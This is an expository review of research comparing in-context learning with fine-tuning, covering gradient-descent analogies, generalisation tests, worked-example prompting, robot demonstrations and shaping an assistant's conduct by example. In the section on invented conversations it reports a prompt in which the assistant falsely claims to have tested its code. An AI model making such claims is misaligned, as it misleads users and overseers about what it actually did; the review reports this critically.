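Gradient descent and matching give the same prediction for the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.2 and a new input of 3. One step of gradient descent gives $w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$, so the prediction is 3. Matching gives the two examples weights of 3 and 6, so the prediction is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. The true rule gives 6, so one step at this learning rate moves the prediction halfway to the correct value.

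*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this equality to prove that the weights of a single attention layer can be chosen so that its output equals the result of one gradient step on a linear model. The proof assumes that the layer has no softmax, the operation that normally turns the matches into shares of attention that add up to one, and that each input and its answer arrive together in one token. In the paper's experiments, such layers were trained on a stream of random linear problems and made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by proving that, for a single layer of this kind and linear-regression data, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one gradient step.

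In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a small, fixed number of ordinary transformer layers, including the softmax, can perform one gradient step on an example. The same holds for one update of ridge regression, a standard method that calculates the best-fitting weights directly. These proofs show only that suitable transformer weights exist, so they also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on linear problems with eight unknown weights to see what training produces. The trained models' predictions closely matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit, and agreed much less with a single gradient step or a single pass through the examples. Many gradient steps would also reach the least-squares answer, so the match does not reveal which procedure the models used.

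The networks in these studies were trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the claim to models trained on ordinary text. For the derivation they also removed the softmax. The output of an attention head for a query $q$, the vector it uses for matching, then splits into two parts:

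$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

$W_0$ comes from the text of the new input, and each $k_i$ and $v_i$ comes from one token of the demonstrations. The head compares $k_i$ with the query and passes on the information in $v_i$. A gradient step on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the scaled error on example $i$. Dai and colleagues therefore say that the demonstrations supply "meta-gradients" and describe conditioning as implicit fine-tuning.

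The two sums have the same form, but it isn't clear that their terms mean the same thing. An error compares a prediction with the right answer, and the derivation doesn't show that $v_i$ does this. Attention without softmax can be written in this form for any text, even text that contains no demonstrations.

Dai and colleagues also compared the two methods on six classification datasets, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. To make fine-tuning resemble conditioning as closely as possible, they changed only the weights that produce $k_i$ and $v_i$, and took one step per example in the order of the prompt. On average, demonstrations corrected 86 to 89% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected, though some of this overlap would arise with any accurate method. The two methods can hardly be equivalent, because their results sometimes differed widely. On short film reviews, the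 smaller model reached 92.7% with demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 70.5% with neither. Dai and colleagues also measured whether the two methods pushed the attention outputs in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and random changes score about 0. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, so the changes had only a little in common.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this line of work conflates the claim that some set of weights lets a transformer carry out gradient descent with the claim that training on text produces such weights. The constructions support only the first claim. If von Oswald and colleagues' construction had the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices would be zero, but the real model's matrices contain far fewer values near zero. One matrix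 in the construction also has to change with the number of examples, whereas a trained model's weights stay fixed.

Shen and colleagues' other main argument is that a model's answers depend on the order of its demonstrations, while gradient descent on the average loss over all examples gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with that version of gradient descent, but not with training on one example at a time, which also depends on order. Dai and colleagues had used that second version, so Shen and colleagues tested it too. With eight demonstrations of a news-topic task in ten different orders, LLaMA 7B's sensitivity to order differed between conditioning and the gradient methods. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

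In 2025, the idea returned in a form that can be proved for a block with an ordinary attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at attention together with the feed-forward network that follows it. Let $a$ be the attention output for a new input on its own, $a_C$ the output when demonstrations precede it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. Then

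$$W a_C = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W (a_C - a)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Running the block with the demonstrations therefore gives exactly the same output as running it without them on slightly different weights. For example, with single numbers $W = 4$, $a = 2$ and $a_C = 3$, the left side is $4 \times 3 = 12$, $\Delta W$ is 2, and the right side is $6 \times 2 = 12$.

Fine-tuning gives a model one new set of weights for all inputs, while in this identity every input gets its own. Suppose that another input, after the same demonstrations, has $a = 1$ and $a_C = 3$. Then $\Delta W$ is 8, so the effective weight is 12 instead of 6. The identity also holds for any preceding text, whether or not it contains examples, and doesn't imply that the change lowers any loss. Dherin and colleagues suggest only that the mechanism may help explain conditioning. *A Simple Generalisation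 of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work. So far, researchers have proved that conditioning amounts to a gradient step only for simplified layers on regression problems. For language models, they have proved the much weaker statement that its effect can be written as a change of weights.

### Different errors from the same examples

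If conditioning worked like fine-tuning, a model should also make similar mistakes with either method. Confavreux and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, both in a prompt and as fine-tuning data. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and the label was "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a hidden straight line the pair fell when plotted. With up to 200 examples per label, both methods reached similar accuracy at a similar speed.

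Prompting with demonstrations and fine-tuning led to different errors. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model was biased towards the diagonal, as if the rule were about which number is larger. When the true line was at 30 degrees, the line that best fitted the model's answers was too steep, and when it was at 60 degrees, the fitted line was too shallow. The model also tended to reuse a demonstration's label for any pair that shared a number with it, especially with few examples. After fine-tuning, the bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

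The model made one error because it treated the examples as a continuous text. When "Baz" and "Rud" examples strictly alternated, it gave every pair it was asked to label whichever label came next in the alternation, even if the prompt already showed that pair with its correct label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

The hidden states in the middle layers also differed. After fine-tuning, they pointed in one of two opposite directions, depending on the label, and lost most other information about the numbers. With demonstrations instead, they still varied with the input. Qwen3 8B showed the same difference.

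### Facts learned in one direction

Both methods generalised about equally well in that task, but on other material one can generalise far better than the other. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a nonexistent film. For some celebrities, the data always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and four names to choose from.

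The model chose the right name almost every time when all the data was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on the same data, even though random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The training data also described a second group of celebrities in both orders, name first and description first, so their names had appeared as completions. The fine-tuned model always preferred one of these names, whatever the description.

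A likely reason is that training on a sentence raises the probability of its later words given its earlier ones. If the name comes first, training makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model's attention heads can find the description there and copy the name beside it.

The gap between conditioning and fine-tuning was smaller on other data. With invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", conditioning had a weaker advantage when the test reversed the comparison. The nonsense words may have made the prompt harder to use, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the model's score considerably. A richer dataset contained 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, again with invented words. The fine-tuned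 model did better than chance on reversed facts from this dataset, probably because other statements in the articles supported the same conclusions. Conditioning still did better overall, but only barely on categories with a single fact in the data.

Lampinen and colleagues then put the data in the model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set largely closed the gap on the celebrities and in many cases beat conditioning on the richer data. The original data already implied the reversed facts, but the model learned them much better when the training set stated them explicitly.

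Most of these data are statements of fact. They don't pair inputs with answers, so they show where a model can use stored information, and say little about whether ten marked messages belong in a prompt or in training. An additional experiment comes closer. The researchers invented "derivatoids", a procedure for rewriting formulas that resembles taking a derivative but has different rules. A demonstration looks like this:

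```
(7**x)*(cos(x)) → (cos(x))*(7**x)+(x**7)*(morp(x))
```

One comparison of conditioning and fine-tuning used a task in which the base and the exponent trade places, an invented function replaces the cosine, and a further rule combines the parts. The tests used combinations of functions that had not appeared together in the examples. With few examples, conditioning generally did better than fine-tuning. Adding examples barely changed conditioning's score, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

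The remedy that worked for facts was less successful here. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers added a short note to each of eight training examples saying what kinds of function it contained, but only if the note came before the answer. The benefit may therefore have come from the model writing a useful intermediate step at test time. Notes written by a language model instead of a program did not bring the same improvement. The researchers describe these experiments as exploratory, and they used only three training sets of each size.

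### Comparisons with models of equal size

Lampinen and colleagues used the same model for both methods, whereas earlier comparisons often used different ones. Some researchers had compared GPT-3, given demonstrations in its prompt, with a fine-tuned model 1/500 its size, and concluded that conditioning generalises better. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion on seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each method 16 examples of a task in which the model judges whether one sentence implies another.

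The main test used sentence pairs that share most of their words, where judging by the overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, "The guard saw the thief" does not imply "The thief saw the guard". The result depends on which models are compared, as the table shows.

| Model with 16 demonstrations | Model fine-tuned on 16 examples | Fine-tuned model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 125 million | −11 |
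| 30 billion | 6.7 billion | +2 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 |

When both methods use models of the same size, conditioning generalises no better than fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. The first row suggests a large advantage for conditioning because it compares models of different sizes. Fine-tuning's large leads at 6.7 and 13 billion weights arise partly because conditioning hardly worked at those sizes. On a second dataset, most of the models given demonstrations scored about as well as they would have by always giving the more common answer.

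Mosbach and colleagues also report stronger results for fine-tuning, but these depend on saving the model at many points during training and keeping the version that did best on the unusual sentence pairs. They acknowledge that using a full test set to choose the version is unrealistic, and show that 50 labelled pairs are enough. That is still three times as many examples as either method received to learn the task.

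Model size mattered in Lampinen and colleagues' study too. On a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, conditioning did worse than fine-tuning on some parts of the richer dataset, including logical inferences. A weak model may not use a long prompt well, even though training can still change its weights.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) made a tightly controlled comparison in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught invented languages, whose sentences are strings of digits, to 18 base models of up to 13 billion weights. A grammar generates each string in stages, replacing larger symbols with smaller ones. One symbol, for instance, becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. These languages could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data, and the prompts contained strings without instructions.

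To score a model, Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to valid strings and to strings that a single edit had made invalid. A score of 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. These figures involve different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also beat conditioning in most models when both used the same number of strings, and its lead grew as that number rose. Conditioning came close in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Conditioning did worst when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the digits in the strings with tokens that are rare in training text, while fine-tuning changed little.

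They then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. The two methods tied, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. This is a very different test from reversing a fact. If B's mother is A, then A has a child called B, so the data imply the answer to the reversed question. Strings from one grammar, however, give no evidence about how someone will alter it, and learning the original perfectly would not lead a model to accept the new strings. In the tests by Mosbach and colleagues, the task stayed the same and only the kind of sentence changed. All three studies call their results generalisation outside the training data, but a method could do well on one test and badly on another.

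Ghosh and colleagues list further reasons why earlier studies disagree, including unequal numbers of examples and fine-tuning that stopped after a single pass through the data. Their strings, like Lampinen and colleagues' facts, are not demonstrations with an input and an answer. The comparison by Mosbach and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary labelled examples, though its models are now very old.

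### Fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, varied model size and the number of examples, and added a third method that combines fine-tuning with conditioning on examples. They fine-tuned a model on prompts that contained demonstrations of the task, then gave it demonstrations again when they tested it. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three Gemma 2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. In the setting with more examples, most tasks had 150.

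| Method | Examples | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30 | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 30 | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Both | 30 | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| Demonstrations only | about 150 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | about 150 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Both | about 150 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, demonstrations beat fine-tuning at every model size. With about 150, fine-tuning was ahead by 8 to 13 points, because its scores had risen while those for demonstrations had stayed the same. Fine-tuning led even though the scores for demonstrations used whichever number of them worked best, up to 100. With the same models and tasks, the better method therefore depended on how many examples were available.

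Combining fine-tuning with demonstrations did best throughout. On another 11 language tasks, the smallest model averaged 84.3% with both methods, while the largest averaged 82.5% with demonstrations alone. The combined method requires training, and the model must also process demonstrations at every use, but it needs few of them. On a subset of the reasoning tasks, most of the improvement came from the first demonstration, and using more than about five helped little.

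The difference was largest on a task where the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must say after each digit whether the count so far is even or odd. With demonstrations alone, the 27-billion-weight model got fewer than 2% of the strings completely right, even with 300 examples. Fine-tuning brought it to 100% after about 100 examples, and combining the two methods did so after about 30. Changing the weights helped little with translation. It slightly improved translation from English into Kurdish but slightly worsened translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, which the model probably already did well.

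Bornschein and colleagues also flipped the labels on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so the model had to answer "No" when it did and "Yes" when it did not. The 27-billion-weight model did very poorly with demonstrations alone. Fine-tuning worked much better, and combining the two worked especially well. In the odds formula, demonstrations have to outweigh a prior that stays in the weights, whereas fine-tuning can change that prior.

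With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning alone seemed to have an advantage on this task because the model was answering almost at random, which gives about 50% on a yes-or-no question. With demonstrations, the model worked out the routes correctly but gave the ordinary answer, which was wrong because the labels were flipped. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt saying that all answers were reversed, both fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning combined with demonstrations improved considerably.

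## Examples given to models trained to follow instructions and to reason

The note that all answers were reversed is closer to how people use current models than a bare list of examples. People normally state the task in words and then add examples, if they add any. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) treats a task instruction as an optional part of the template, though researchers often include one for instruction-tuned models. A chat prompt also contains markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and it may begin with a developer's standing instructions. Training has also given the model habits, such as answering whatever the user sends.

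These habits can interfere with demonstrations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that examples lowered instruction-tuned models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-round conversation, and that more examples lowered them further. With a prompt that contained the example questions but not their answers, the first-round score was only 4.29 out of 10. The model sometimes tried to answer all the example questions along with the real one.

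One hypothesis is that adding examples to an instruction helps when the instruction leaves part of the task unspecified. "Mark each message as urgent or not urgent" doesn't define what a company counts as urgent, and ten marked messages would partly clarify it. "Add these two numbers and give the total in digits" fully specifies the task, so examples should add nothing. Almost any instruction leaves something out, so the hypothesis is hard to refute if researchers look for the omission only after seeing the scores. The most useful evidence comes from tests that compare the effect of similar examples when the instruction is complete and when it is incomplete.

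### Worked solutions in mathematics

For mathematics problems, the usual demonstration is a worked solution that shows the steps before the answer. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it helped the models of 2022 considerably. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether it still helps. They gave instruction-tuned models 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. The models had between half a billion and 72 billion weights and came mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using standard mathematical markup.

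At first, eight worked solutions raised the scores on the grade-school problems because the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. If a model boxed the number 6 and then remarked that this was fewer than 15, the software would read 15. The worked solutions ended with "So the answer is" and a number, which the software could read. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the boxed number, the zero-shot prompts did better than all the others. That comparison corrected the scoring only for the zero-shot outputs, but the advantage of examples also disappeared in later tests that corrected it for all outputs.

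This is close to a controlled test of the hypothesis. The examples helped when the scoring software required a format that the instruction hadn't mentioned, and stopped helping when the software read the format that the instruction had specified. Another result also supports the hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and the working in the examples with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is". Under the old scoring, these prompts still did better than prompts without examples, but scores fell to the zero-shot level when the phrase was removed.

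With corrected scoring throughout, they tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as taking the most similar solved problems or the most complex ones. Most of the scores were equal to or lower than the zero-shot scores. When they varied the number of examples, scores on the grade-school problems occasionally improved by around 0.2 points, which is fewer than three problems. On the competition problems, nearly every prompt with examples did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

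Examples did significantly improve the results of three weaker models, Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the same instruction and the same corrected scoring. "Reason step by step" is enough for a model that can already produce the steps, but these models apparently needed to see examples of them.

Harder or better examples made little difference to the strong models. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the standard examples, and in a few settings they beat the zero-shot prompt. But when Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", accuracy usually changed little. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

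The paper's own error counts show that "ignore" is too strong a word. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the grade-school problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, so it scored 86% either way. But it got only 91 problems wrong both times. With the examples, 92 wrong answers became right and 91 right answers became wrong, a change for about one problem in seven. The examples therefore affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that it learned anything from the solutions, since trivial changes of layout can also flip individual answers.

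### Three examples on top of complete rules

Examples can lower a model's accuracy even when the instruction states the task in full. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models prompts that stated the full rules of a penalty shoot-out between two teams, provided a commentary on five shots each, and asked who won. Some versions had strange rules, under which a team scored by missing or the lowest score won. The models answered 100 questions under each of seven sets of rules. Their average accuracy was 94.6% without examples and 81.8% with three solved examples that followed the same rules.

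The comparison favours the zero-shot prompts, because Albright and colleagues drew the questions for the few-shot prompts from the half that the models had found hardest. This choice explains at most about 5.4 of the 12.8 points lost. Without examples, 5.4% of the answers were wrong, so even if all those errors fell in the harder half, the error rate there would be 10.8%, which is 5.4 points higher.

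The clearest case of examples lowering accuracy is DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Without examples, it made no mistakes, even on the harder questions. With examples, its accuracy averaged 92%, ranging from 88% to 98% depending on the rules. Qwen2.5 72B scored about 98% with or without examples. The 14 models lost 11.8 points on average even under the ordinary rules, compared with 14.6 under the strangest combination, so the strangeness of the rules was not the main problem.

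Albright and colleagues are not sure why this happened, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the layout. The prompt marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", then ended with a bare "A:", as a prompt for a base model would. The length of the example answers may also have mattered, because the question included an instruction to reason first, and short example answers would have encouraged the models to write less reasoning.

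DeepSeek had reported the same problem with the original R1. Its January 2025 paper says that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format.

More general advice still favours examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends examples that cover the range of expected inputs, include every class and share exactly the same structure. According to the guide, performance should improve up to four to eight examples and gain little beyond about 20. These numbers don't hold for every task. The strong models in Cheng and colleagues' tests usually did best with no examples, while Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving on satellite images far beyond 20 examples.

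### Images whose categories need showing

In *Absurd World*, the examples repeated what the rules already stated. Examples could add information to some of the questions in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tested image-reading models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images of materials. For 506 of the questions, the images came from existing collections of microscope images that specialists had sorted into categories, such as types of alloy surface or components of steel. These questions listed the categories but did not explain what each one looks like. The other 994 questions were about figures from published papers.

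The table shows accuracy in percent with different numbers of examples, drawn at random from the same source as the question. The figures are averages calculated from the results for the four types of question. The totals in the paper can't be right, since the models' totals are lower than their scores on every type.

| Model | Sorted images: none | Two | Four | Figures: none | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
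| GPT-4o | 52.2 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 42.7 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 69.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.7 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

GPT-4o fits the hypothesis well. On the sorted images, two examples raised its score by 17 points and 16 raised it to 73.5%, though human experts scored 88.9%. On the figures, two examples did not change its score. A labelled image of an alloy shows what the specialists meant by a category, but an answered question about one paper's figure contains little that helps answer a question about another.

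Llama 4 Maverick fits less well, because it gained 10 points on the figures too. The instruction was to answer with only the letter of an option, and the software limited each answer to 32 tokens. Examples may have helped Maverick keep to this format, even though the instruction had already specified it.

Other models got worse with two examples. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 44.7% to 34.2% on the sorted images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell, but with four examples it rose far above its original score. Most of that change came from the alloy surfaces, where its accuracy went from 50.6% to 26.6% with two examples and 81.7% with four. Each of these questions offered three answers, and two examples can show at most two of them. As the experiments with animal names showed, models can be less likely to give an answer that the examples don't include. That would explain the drop, but GPT-4o improved from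 60.3% to 87.6% with equally incomplete prompts. Examples can therefore help when an instruction leaves something out, but only if the model is able to use them.

### Computer tasks and robots

Agents that operate software often need only the instruction. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), an agent succeeded on 31 of 42 computer tasks whether or not it had a demonstration. It succeeded on three others only with a demonstration, which showed a route through menus that the agent could not find by itself. It completed two tasks without a demonstration, failed them when the demonstration was a plain list of actions, and succeeded again when the list had a clearer structure. For two more tasks, the demonstration contained coordinates or colours that did not match the new task.

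Examples can help robots more. The instruction "Cover the pot with its lid" gives the goal, but not where to grip the lid or how to lower it. A description of those movements would be long and hard to write, while a recording shows them directly.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, trained a model to control a two-armed robot using camera images, an instruction in words and one demonstration. On six tasks that had not appeared in its training, it succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 13.7% for a version trained on the same data without demonstrations. On the task involving a pot and its lid, the success rates were 47% and 0%.

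The model had to learn to use demonstrations. When trained on 400 hours of recordings instead of 10,000, it succeeded only 13.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the version without demonstrations.

A robot that depends on demonstrations will also fail if they show the wrong thing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, studied a model that repeatedly looks up the four stored frames most similar to its current camera image, each with the action the demonstrator took. On 12 tasks from its training, it succeeded 87.9% of the time with demonstrations of the right task and 1.7% with demonstrations of another task. On eight tasks it had not trained on, success fell from 26.2% to 0.6%, though it never succeeded on five of those even with the right demonstrations.

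These figures describe one trained version of the model. Three other published versions rarely succeeded with either kind of demonstration, so they showed no such dependence. Even among demonstrations of the right task, it mattered which ones were used. Across 19 tasks, the model succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five demonstrations that had worked best in earlier trials, and in 43.8% with the five that had worked worst. Choosing the demonstrations that looked most like the scene gave 55.7%, no better than choosing at random, whereas similar examples had helped in the text classification tests described earlier.

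Both of these models were trained specifically on prompts with demonstrations. General-purpose models can now control robots too, and they depend on demonstrations much less. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra directed a simulated robot arm using an instruction and written notes from earlier attempts. It succeeded 92.6% of the time without a demonstration and 96.5% when it could consult a video of the task. On long tasks in which the objects had moved, the video raised success from 72% to 84%. The agent got these results by looking up short clips as it reached each step. Giving it the whole video or still frames instead added at most 2 points on the long tasks.

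*JustRUA* (2026) reports mixed effects from a demonstration given to robot agents that also run on GPT-6. Over 42 attempts, giving the agents 16 still images from a successful attempt cut collisions between the robot's arms from 6 to 0 and dropped objects from 26 to 20, but empty grasps rose from 47 to 50. Agents that used a library they had built themselves also had no collisions, and had only 33 empty grasps, so a demonstration may not have been necessary to prevent the collisions.

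### When the instruction and the examples disagree

Ren and colleagues also gave their robot demonstrations that conflicted with the instruction, such as ones showing a different object or order of steps. They ran 50 trials of each task with a matching demonstration and 50 with a conflicting one. The table shows how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it followed the instructed order, in percent.

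| Task | Success, matching | Success, conflicting | Order, matching | Order, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tissue box | 78 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick up a crisp canister | 66 | 42 | 100 | 80 |
| Put three items in a pot | 86 | 24 | 96 | 14 |
| Put a vase and a cup in a box | 74 | 40 | 100 | 32 |
| Move books into a box | 52 | 8 | 90 | 22 |
| Pour water | 48 | 14 | 92 | 12 |
| Average | 67.3 | 23.7 | 96.3 | 43.3 |

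The robot mostly did what the demonstration showed, partly because of how Ren and colleagues trained it. They left the instruction blank in 20% of the training samples so that the demonstration would remain the main specification of the task. The training demonstrations also showed the same task as the robot's own recording, so training never required the model to ignore one.

Enough examples can override an instruction, even in language models trained to follow instructions. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller in which models shifted from following the instruction to following the pattern after repeated contradictory demonstrations. Standard capability tests did not predict well which models would shift. The odds formula would predict this shift if the instruction sets the starting odds and each contradictory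 example lowers the odds of following it.

The conflict is easier to handle when the prompt explains how to resolve it. In half of Bao and colleagues' main tests, GPT-6 Astra received an instruction with a different goal from the one in the video, and the prompt stated which parts of the video no longer applied. The outdated video did not lower the success rate on any of the four groups of tasks. On two, the agent succeeded every time with or without it, and on the other two it succeeded more often with the video (100% against 88% without it, and 90% against 85%).

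## Setting a model's general conduct by example

Most of the examples so far specified one task each. An assistant has to handle whatever people send it, including requests that nobody foresaw and requests it should refuse. Its developers cannot demonstrate all of these, but in place of a specification of its whole conduct they can write a few good replies and hope that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

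### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tried to use examples to make base models with up to 52 billion weights act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Two of them wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a human and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. The software put these in the prompt, added a real user's message, and had the model write the assistant's next turn. The assistant doesn't refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation in any of the 14 conversations.

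To measure the effect, they wrote about 200 test items, each with a better and a worse reply to a query. They counted the reply whose probability the query raised by the larger factor as the model's choice, a correction much like Brown and colleagues'. Including the conversations in the prompt improved the choices, especially for larger models. Scores rose even on the items about harm, although the prompt contained no refusals. Base models are trained on a great deal of text about courteous, competent people, who seldom help others hurt someone. The 14 conversations may have been enough to make the model likely to reply as that kind of character.

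Two other results are harder to interpret. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, and less with it. But the prompted models also received an explicit request for a non-toxic completion, so the difference can't be attributed to the conversations alone. The prompt also made small models worse at writing Python functions and the two largest better. In that test, the assistant's turn began with a statement that it had tested the function and knew it was correct, which could itself make correct code more likely. The statement was also untrue, which conflicts with the prompt's aim of producing an honest assistant.

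### Training the prompt into the weights

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room in the context window and requires extra computation at every use. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems but has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list predicts that new texts will begin with 1, 2, 3, and doesn't give 64 any special probability at the start.

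They wanted a model that behaves as if it had just read the conversations. Their method, context distillation, trains it to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model gives with it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the one in training. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In practice the procedure had four steps:

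1. Collect samples of text, half of them from ordinary training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the answers marked as the assistant's.
2. Put the 14 conversations in front of each sample, followed by the marker that opens a human's turn.
3. Run the largest model over the whole text. For every token of the sample, store the 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities.
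4. Train models of every size to reproduce these probabilities when they read the sample without the conversations. All other tokens count together as a 51st option.

Suppose that at some position the prompted model gives "Sure" 60%, "No" 10% and everything else 30%, while the model in training gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The loss is

$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.78$$

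If training moves the probabilities to 50%, 10% and 40%, the loss falls to about 0.02. Nobody has to write new examples, because the prompted model supplies the targets. The smaller models learned from the 52-billion-weight model's probabilities, so they may have picked up some of its other abilities.

On many tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones and better than models fine-tuned directly on the conversations, though much of the advantage over the fine-tuned models disappeared when those models also received two short conversations in the prompt. People who compared the models in live conversation slightly preferred the full prompt. At both sizes tested, the distilled version won 46% of comparisons against the same model prompted with all 14 conversations. Models prompted with a single conversation won 44% and 47%, so distillation seems to have lost about as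 much as deleting the other 13 conversations.

### Three examples and a claim about style

By 2023, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample replies and then training it on people's preferences between replies. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training mostly teaches a style, and that the base model already had the knowledge in the answers.

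One line of evidence compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 queries. At each position in its replies, the base model received the query and the reply so far. The base model ranked the chat model's next token first at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", and seldom names or facts.

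This is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that training changed only the style, because the base model always continued words that the chat model had already chosen. In a 200-token reply, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them can determine the rest. Almost any model will continue "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with a refusal, but the base model might never have started one. The word "cannot" makes a large difference to the person who asked, even though it may look stylistic in a list of frequent words.

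Their other evidence is a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that they call URIAL. It contains a general description of a good assistant and three queries with carefully written replies. The replies open warmly, use numbered points where that suits the question, and end with a friendly summary. Unlike the conversations of 2021, this prompt shows how to refuse. One query asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply explains what is wrong with that and suggests better ways of dealing with the theft.

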